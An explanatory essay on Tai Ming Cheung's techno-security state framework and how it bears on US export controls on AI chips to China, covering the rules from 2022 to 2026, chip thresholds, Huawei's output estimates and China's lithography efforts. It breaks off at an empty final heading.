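# Tai Ming Cheung's techno-security state framework and US export controls on AI chips to China

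## What is a techno-security state, and how do China and the United States differ as examples?

A techno-security state is a country whose government organizes innovation around national security. The term comes from Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. His book *Innovate to Dominate: The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* (Cornell University Press, August 2022) sets out the concept and compares China with the United States. Two months after it was published, the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. Cheung finished the book before those controls existed, so what his framework implies about them has to be inferred.

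Cheung began the research in the late 2000s and early 2010s, when Americans still regarded China as a partner, he recalls in UC San Diego's *Innovate to Dominate*, an interview that shares the book's title. By the time he finished, two consecutive US administrations had made competition with China a top security priority. The US Department of Defense paid for the research, according to The China Project's review of the book, *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*. The book's central question, whether China will overtake the United States, reflects the sponsor's interest, though Cheung also warns against exaggerating the Chinese threat.

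Cheung (2022), in *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, a policy brief drawn from the book, defines techno-security states as "innovation-centered, security-maximizing regimes" that prioritise technological, defence and national security capabilities. These states have expansive security requirements because their leaders perceive heightened threats and powerful domestic coalitions favour security, so a large arms industry alone does not qualify a country. Cheung (2022), in *Book Talk*, a podcast interview, says he is concerned with strategic capability rather than the commercial marketplace, and also counts Russia as a techno-security state.

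Four earlier books laid much of the groundwork for Cheung's framework. Etel Solingen's edited volume *Scientists and the State* (1994) covered the domestic and international conditions under which scientists and governments work together. Richard Samuels's *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994) traced how Japan acquired foreign technology, spread it through its industry and built on it with its own research. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examined how American distrust of big government affected Cold War strategy, and Linda Weiss's *America Inc.?* (2014) examined the ties between US security agencies and private enterprise. Cheung draws on this small literature to identify five factors that help explain how a techno-security state is built and how well it performs.

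### The five factors

| Factor | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | How grave a danger leaders see abroad, and how early they respond | Early: the US a high-priority threat since the end of the 1990s | Late: China a serious concern only in the late 2010s |
| Coordination | Who directs the work | Centralized, top-down | Decentralized, bottom-up |
| Governance regime | How the state secures the cooperation of firms and institutes | Controlled interdependence | Governed interdependence |
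| Hybridization | How far public and private, civilian and military institutions merge | Early stage | Mature stage |
| Techno-nationalist ideology | How closed or open the state is in acquiring and sharing technology | Techno-nationalist dependence | Techno-nationalist primacy |

The two countries' threat perceptions differ mainly in timing. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 convinced Chinese leaders that they faced a grave danger. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes their response, the 995 New High Technology Program, which started work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealth aircraft. American officials thought Chinese forces were far behind, and after September 11, 2001 they were occupied with other wars. In Cheung's account, US threat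 perception began to change with the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, a Pentagon plan to restore the US lead in military technology, and hardened with the National Security Strategy of 2017.

China used central coordination to develop its nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, crewed spaceflight and supercomputers. This approach can handle only a select number of high-priority projects, a limit Cheung calls intentional. The United States divides the work among agencies with separate missions. In 2022 Cheung wrote that these agencies "coordinate closely together", but by 2025 he was describing "endemic bureaucratic fragmentation" among competing departments, so he has since qualified this placement in the table.

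The governance regime needs more explanation, because Cheung's labels are not self-evident. "Interdependence" here means that the state and the organizations doing the work need each other, and the adjective in front describes how the state gets its way. Suppose a government wants a new radar chip:

- Under *controlled* interdependence, a ministry assigns the job to a research institute, supervises it by administrative order and penalizes failure. This is the system China inherited from Maoist central planning, and it persists because the state still owns most of the sector.
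- Under *steered* interdependence, the government publishes a plan, puts money behind it and relies more on markets to find the means. The economist Barry Naughton calls this style of policy "grand steerage".
- Under *governed* interdependence, the American arrangement, an agency shares the cost with a private firm. The agency gets the chip, and the firm gets a profit at lower risk.

China had been gradually moving from control towards steering. Cheung's example is the New Whole-of-Nation System, a scheme from the late 2010s that raises money for key technologies through financial markets and government investment funds. After the authorities cracked down on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in 2021, Cheung was no longer sure the shift would continue.

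Cheung sees one of the widest gaps between the two countries in hybridization. The United States has federally funded research centres, firms with a public-interest mission, and consortia that join companies, universities and agencies. By 2022, China had only laid the foundations for such a system. The American system is mature, but its defence procurement has become so rigid that the Pentagon deals mostly with long-standing contractors, and it often adapts civilian inventions late.

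The last factor ranges from states that trust only closed, state-controlled innovation to market-minded ones that share technology for profit and strategic advantage. Cheung calls China's position techno-nationalist dependence, because it seeks self-reliance but needs foreign technology to achieve it. He considers this a sound strategy, with low risk and high reward, and expected foreign knowledge to remain essential for a long time. He calls the US position techno-nationalist primacy, because the country meets its own security needs and supplies others. Decades of primacy have left it with little interest in foreign know-how and with legal and bureaucratic obstacles to sharing technology, even with Canada, Britain and Australia. As the supplier, the United States can withhold technology that China needs, and Cheung judged in 2022 that a technological break would hurt China's techno-security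 state far more than America's.

In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, Cheung names three of the five factors as the principal drivers for China: threat perception, top-down coordination and techno-nationalist dependence. For the United States, he puts the most emphasis on the partnership between government and business.

### How China's methods fit together

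Cheung attributes China's progress to three complementary methods. In one of them, selective authoritarian mobilization and innovation (SAMI), leaders choose a few projects, run them from the top of the party, and mobilize the country's best people and institutions. The resulting innovation may be original or build on foreign work.

Where China lacks the technology, it follows a sequence that Cheung abbreviates as IDAR (introduce, digest, assimilate, re-innovate). Engineers obtain a foreign design, lawfully or otherwise, learn how it works, make it part of domestic production and then develop an improved version. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of building one shared economic and technological base for civilian and military needs, gives both of these methods more to draw on. Weapons makers can then use commercial advances in communications, and civilian industry can use military research.

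Cheung's standard example of SAMI is China's programme to develop nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite". When it began in the mid-1950s, China was poor and had a rudimentary scientific base, so the leadership funded a handful of projects and gave little to the rest. In 1962 the party created a Central Special Commission to oversee these projects. The commission had authority across a fragmented bureaucracy, and fear of war made the mobilization easy to justify.

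The other two methods played a much smaller part. Most Chinese research institutes of the period copied foreign equipment, but the weapons scientists, as Cheung tells it, had to innovate because they could not get foreign technology. The conventional arms industry relied on absorption, and struggled for decades with its early dependence on Soviet designs. Military-civil fusion in its present form came half a century later. A further weakness of the programme was that its originality seems not to have extended beyond the laboratory, and China produced few of the weapons it had designed. The programme is good evidence that the Chinese state can reach a fixed military goal in isolation, but it provides much less evidence about China's ability to make a complex product in quantity.

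Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, put economic growth first and cut funding for strategic programmes. These programmes regained some support after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but Xi Jinping, leader since 2012, made national security and innovation top priorities alongside economic development. According to Cheung, Xi was haunted by the collapse of the Soviet Union and feared internal, political and emerging threats more than foreign armies. In April 2014 he unveiled the Holistic National Security Outlook, a doctrine that makes security at least as important as development. In Cheung's reading, China's surroundings had not become radically worse by then, but its leaders saw them differently. This fits the definition of a techno-security state, which rests on perceived threats.

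The Innovation-Driven Development Strategy turned this outlook into a technology policy. Cheung calls the strategy "state-directed but market-supported", and it applies SAMI to core and emerging technologies. Its first stage, up to 2020, was to speed up existing large projects, including high-end general-purpose chips, chip-making equipment and 5G networks.

Cheung writes that as Xi worked on the armed forces, security and innovation in his first years, he came to see military-civil fusion as the link between them. The policy had been a middling priority under earlier leaders, but Xi made it a national one in 2015. He became head of a new commission for it in January 2017 and secured approval in March 2018 for a formal strategy, which the government has never published. The policy faced considerable obstacles. The China Project notes that Chinese professionals typically spend their whole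 career inside one closed institutional system, and that China had done little to train people to work across these systems. In 2023 Xi proposed a larger scheme, which Cheung calls national strategic integration, to join the most strategic parts of the civilian and military systems.

*Inside China's Techno-Security State* (Cheung, 2022) also lists military strengthening and "economic securitization" among Xi's lines of effort. Economic securitization means protecting key industries and supply chains from foreign disruption. It was the last of these efforts to emerge, in the late 2010s. Cheung calls the May 2018 US sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, "a major wake-up call for Beijing". China's leaders were thus preparing for technological pressure from Washington more than four years before the chip controls.

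### The verdict in 2022

Cheung concluded in the July 2022 policy brief that the American techno-security state remained "much stronger and more innovative" than the Chinese one, but that its lead was steadily eroding. He blamed rigid US institutions, the global spread of technological capacity and the pace of China's effort. In *Book Talk* he said China was half a generation to a generation behind the leading countries, except in a few areas where it excelled.

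Cheung lists China's strengths as Xi's personal drive, the capacity to plan and mobilize from the centre, and skill in absorbing foreign technology. Its weaknesses are research managed by administrative order, dependence on foreign technology, and barriers within the party and the wider system. He lists the American strengths as public-private partnership, a deep scientific base, technology exports and foreign ties, and an anti-statist outlook. The American weaknesses are a rigid procurement system and its growing reliance on civilian technology, slowness to see China as a threat, and "an increasingly broken political system".

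Cheung did not think either outcome was settled. The United States could keep a shrinking lead if it reformed procurement and opened up more to foreign partners. To overtake it, China would have to move from controlled to steered interdependence, carry hybridization through and improve central coordination. Steering requires the state to give up some decisions, which is in tension with stronger central coordination, and the brief does not explain how Xi would manage both. In 2025 Cheung still thought China had "a long way to go" overall, but saw it catching up in select areas such as quantum computing, hypersonics and high-performance computing. He also warned that US cuts to research funding could help China overtake the United States sooner.

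### Doubts about the Chinese model

Other countries have also used all three methods. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, concentrated American talent on one goal under central command. Japan's arms makers, South Korea's car makers and shipbuilders, and Brazil's aircraft industry all absorbed foreign technology in much the way IDAR describes. These parallels fit Cheung's account, which builds on Samuels's study of Japan. In 2025 he offered Vannevar Bush, who directed American research in the Second World War, as a model for Washington. The parallels blur the contrast between a statist China and an anti-statist America, though Cheung wrote in 2022 that the divide "is not completely black and white".

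The loss of selectivity is more damaging. SAMI worked for the bomb because so little else competed for money and engineers. Under Xi, the priorities have multiplied to cover most of advanced industry, so the state no longer concentrates its resources. Cheung's chapter on the model, *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement* (2022), counts disciplined project selection among its strengths. By 2025, he acknowledged that selectivity "was no longer a core characteristic" and wrote that the S in SAMI now stood for "strong".

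He regards this as growth, not a loss of discipline. China is far richer than it was in the 1950s, and the New Whole-of-Nation System brings in market funding and consortia of companies and universities, including about two dozen at the central level. His strongest evidence is the range of new missiles, uncrewed aircraft and laser weapons shown at the Beijing parade in September 2025. His figures outside the arms industry are less encouraging. China had 33 large scientific facilities and projects between 1960 and 2010 and was on course for more than 70 by the end of 2025, but only a handful are world-class.

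Xi's concentration of power may also make officials and scientists afraid to take technical risks, and the harm could be greatest in fields such as AI, robotics and cloud computing. Cheung concedes most of this. In his book, he calls the concentration of power in Xi the gravest risk to the techno-security state, and in *Book Talk* he described an echo chamber, a state that often picks winners badly and too little competition. The party has since tightened its hold further by creating a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 that answers to Xi.

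Cheung said very little about AI specifically in 2022. The July brief mentions it once, in a list with 5G, quantum technology, clean energy and other emerging fields. In the interview he credited China with advances in AI, though more in the use of information than in the technology. He argued, against the worry about central control, that early state intervention can do more for emerging core technologies than bottom-up market support. The bomb programme only partly supports that claim, because its scientists knew from other countries' success that the goal was attainable. Chip makers trying to catch up with foreign rivals have the same assurance, but researchers at the frontier of AI do not. This suggests that SAMI should suit the pursuit of advanced chips better than the invention of new kinds of AI, provided that China can also manufacture the chips it designs.

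## How do the US controls on AI chips work, and how have they changed since October 2022?

The US controls restrict the AI chips China can buy and the machines and expertise it needs to make its own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first of them on 7 October 2022. A company must apply to the bureau for a licence before it exports a listed item, but for most items in the 2022 rule the bureau adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse.

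### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the controls mainly on military grounds. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

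Military-civil fusion was part of the bureau's argument for the controls. Some earlier controls generally applied only when Americans knew they were contributing to a prohibited military use, and the bureau argued that fusion made this harder to tell. The argument does not depend on fusion succeeding, since even a partly merged system can hide the final user.

Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip above a set performance threshold, or a computer containing such a chip. They also needed a licence to supply many kinds of parts for a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion high-precision calculations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet.

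The bureau applied similar limits to chipmaking. It added certain manufacturing equipment to its control list, and it required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knew that a plant in China would use it to make advanced chips. The bureau could consider applications case by case for plants in China owned by American or allied companies.

The controls restrict the activities of "US persons" as well as exports of goods. An American engineer who services a machine at an advanced Chinese chip plant needs a licence, even if the machine falls outside US export rules.

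Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, has its processors manufactured in Taiwan by TSMC. A control on goods leaving the United States would miss them, so the bureau used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It works in steps:

1. The chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product.
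2. The chip must exceed the performance threshold.
3. The seller must know that the chip, or a product containing it, is going to China.

TSMC uses American software and machines to make its advanced AI chips, so they meet the first condition. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC therefore faces the same barrier as one that buys from Nvidia. The United States imposed this control unilaterally. Cheung's book predates it, but his idea of techno-nationalist primacy helps explain how the United States could regulate a factory in Taiwan. The factory could not easily do without American suppliers.

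### How the threshold works

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. Including it lets regulators compare a chip that does many rough calculations with one that does fewer precise ones.

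Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. It exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but fell outside the rule because its connection to other chips ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower connection is a handicap in training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but it doesn't slow the individual chip.

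In October 2023 the bureau removed the connection speed from the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also gave the calculation its present name, total processing performance, and wrote it as:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS counts trillions of combined multiply-and-add steps per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, and the A100 still scores 4,992.

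A chip scoring 4,800 now needed a licence whatever its connection speed. The bureau added lower thresholds based on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without such a measure, a manufacturer could sell several small, efficient chips that together did the work of a restricted one. For data-centre chips below 4,800, the new lines were:

- a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, or
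- a score of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall below these thresholds. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the controls would cover a chip with its score.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
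|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Escaped | Caught |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Would have escaped | Escaped |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Caught | Caught |

The H20 also exposed a weakness in total processing performance as a measure, which covers arithmetic but not memory. A chip running a finished AI model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H20 can read its memory about twice as fast as the A100, which made it attractive for running models despite its low score.

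The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might be diverted to China. It covered Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were, because the bureau feared they would set up servers abroad and train their models there.

### Reversals from 2024 to early 2026

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. The same rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted more chipmaking equipment and created new foreign direct product rules to cover equipment made abroad. A companion rule changed the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which specified exports need a licence.

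A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI diffusion rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed AI models (the numerical values a model learns in training). Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

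They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes lasting uncertainty about which parts of the rule were still valid.

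US policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, which in effect stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese government had also become an obstacle, since its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

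In September 2025 the bureau also extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. It suspended this change for a year from 10 November, during a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed, taking effect on 15 January 2026, nine months after the US blocked the H20. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score.

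The bureau attached several conditions. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders and that shipments of a product to China would not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, including those using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory, working in the United States, had to test samples from every shipment.

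The easier policy covered only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through America on their way to China. This let the US government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The policy also applied only to users inside China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s for its own data centre in another country still faced a presumption of denial.

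### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The controls did not cover renting chips. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. So from 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to put restricted chips in its own data centre in Malaysia but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator.

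The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading developers use to train a model.

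Data centres that share work over a network count as one, because a customer might otherwise split a large job among several sites. A company could perhaps still rent smaller amounts of computing power at unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model that way. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made equipment and cases where an operator changes customers after the chips have arrived.

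Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they do not, they risk restrictions on future chip supplies.

As Morrison Foerster explains, the bureau made several other changes in the same document:

- It required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned users.
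- It made it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as unrestricted.
- It formally repealed most of the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after the government had stopped intending to enforce it.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced a halt to its licensed sales on 17 November, the day after the bureau made the new rule public. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, had reported in July that Washington had approved a wider group of buyers, but that deliveries were still negligible and both governments were scrutinizing the trade. A US licence could not guarantee a sale if Beijing discouraged the purchase.

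Sales then rose sharply, and in the quarter ending 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. The Reuters story *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, telling investors that "we are no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

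The new rule mainly concerns data centres outside China, so it does not obviously explain why Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China. The company had permission to export them, as Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Pressure on Nvidia at home may have contributed. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News attributes his departure partly to his relationship with the head of a firm under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal.

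### What the reversals suggest about US coordination

Applying Cheung's comparison to the chip controls is an inference, but parts of the record support his later view that American agencies are fragmented. The bureau identified Chinese use of overseas servers as a danger in 2023 but did not restrict renting them until three years later. It then announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the measure could help the department answer its critics.

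Fragmentation does not explain the sharpest changes, though, because those came from the top. A new administration abandoned the diffusion rule, and the H200 policy followed a meeting between two presidents. The bureau could put these decisions into effect quickly because US law lets it change export controls without first consulting the public. The problem seems to be that the same leaders wanted incompatible things: to deny China computing power, keep it buying American technology, collect revenue from the sales and preserve a trade truce. More central control would not settle which of these should come first.

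The controls also strain governed interdependence, the partnership between government and business that Cheung emphasizes most for the United States, because Nvidia loses a market for the sake of the state's security goal. Huang called giving up that market "a disservice to our country", and he lobbied before the January rule. Since his departure, Nvidia has created a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

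Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls despite "fits and starts", which is a fair reading of the rules as a whole. The interruptions still mattered because chips bought during them keep working after controls tighten again. Chinese companies could buy the A800 for about a year, the H20 for longer, and billions of dollars' worth of H200-class chips in one quarter of 2026.

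## Have the controls slowed China's drive for self-reliance in AI chips, or spurred it?

Cheung's framework supports two opposed predictions about the chip controls. One follows from techno-nationalist dependence. If China needs foreign technology to become self-reliant, losing access should set it back. Cheung made this argument in general terms in July 2022, writing that a US-led decoupling would put the long-term viability of China's ambitions "in grave doubt". He thought a break in ordinary trade would hurt both countries, but in security technology he expected China to lose much more than the United States, because China clearly benefited from American knowledge while the benefits to the United States were mixed.

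The other prediction, based on threat perception, is that a ban on chips should make the Chinese state mobilize. Since the late 1990s, Chinese leaders had used their fear of the United States as a reason to build up strategic technology, and Cheung called that fear a "hugely powerful existential motivating factor". Cheung was not writing about AI chips in either case, so applying his arguments to them is an inference. Both predictions could come true, since China could try much harder and still end up with fewer chips than it would have bought without the ban.

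### China's chip programme

The Chinese government was paying for chip self-reliance well before 2022. Its main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The New Whole-of-Nation System adds money from financial markets to such state funding.

Three companies do most of China's work on AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend processors, SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing high-bandwidth memory. Huawei was already good at design. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the Ascend 910 of 2019 was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world. But TSMC made the chip in Taiwan, and US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

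SMIC's main handicap is in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

China is trying to build both kinds of machine. A Shanghai company has delivered the first five Chinese immersion DUV systems, the most capable type of DUV machine, and chip plants are now testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Chinese suppliers are much stronger in etching and deposition, the steps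 that carve and coat the wafer.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. The prototype generated EUV light but had produced no chips by August 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a separate effort by a Shanghai start-up, whose 15-watt light source is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, because a dim source exposes wafers too slowly to be worth running.

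Forecasts for Chinese EUV vary widely, partly because some are for a machine that works and others are for machines in commercial numbers. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Graylin, Triolo and colleagues relay a similar estimate of about five years from Chinese contacts at an AI conference in Shanghai. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history to forecast commercial numbers in the late 2030s. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

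### The five factors applied to chips

China intensified its drive for self-reliance in response to perceived threats. Within weeks of the US sanctions on ZTE in 2018, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors, as Kristy Loke recounts in the essays by Graylin and colleagues.

Coordination is highly centralised. Experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, reportedly guided the DUV project, and Reuters described Huawei as coordinating a network of companies and state institutes on EUV. Paul Triolo, who also attended the Shanghai conference, expects the government to help divide SMIC's advanced production among chip designers. Many designers are competing for that capacity, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls the shortage a more immediate constraint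 than design. A programme as selective as the one that built the atomic bomb would have backed one or two designers, so the number competing for SMIC's capacity illustrates how SAMI has lost its selectivity.

In chips, China's governance regime combines steering with control, although in 2022 Cheung wondered whether Xi was going back to direct control. The government steers the industry through investment funds and stock-market listings, and Triolo expects CXMT's listing to pay for more memory production. Pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic chips is closer to an order.

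Hybridization has advanced mainly between public and private institutions. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Huawei, a private company, leads work by state institutes and that a Shanghai government investor backs the chip designer Biren. There is less sign here of military-civil fusion.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is still the programme's biggest weakness. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, showed processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to order about two million of these dies. The EUV prototype is still in the early steps of the IDAR sequence.

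### How much Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2026 differ, but in all of them its share of the world's AI computing power is very small. McGuire combined assumptions about production with Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). Feith cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to a Senate committee. Epoch AI's estimate, which it summarized in September 2026, is the most detailed and starts from the memory available for each type of chip.

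| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Equivalent to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of US production |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million of its H100 chips from 2022. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. The comparison is based on the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates Huawei's relative computing power because Huawei's software is less mature.

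Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips as follows:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which does without high-bandwidth memory and uses a slower kind, probably from CXMT
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 of the Ascend 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 more of the 950DT, with smuggled memory

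About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The shortage is already affecting customers. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

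The Ascend 950 is also rated slower than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei now relies much more on SMIC and has shrunk the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres so that more of them work. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. With an illustrative rate of one defect per five square centimetres, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

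As a result, the 950 delivers about half the computing performance of the H100. Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on the low-precision calculations often used to run AI models. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use.

Huawei has sped up its roadmap. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It also links thousands of weaker chips into one system, and it plans to start stacking layers of processor circuits in 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Nvidia's stacked chips should arrive by 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until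 2030.

The shortage of computing dies is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC also makes phone chips and serves Huawei's rivals. So Huawei may have enough dies but too little memory, while smaller designers struggle to get any dies.

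### Slowed or spurred?

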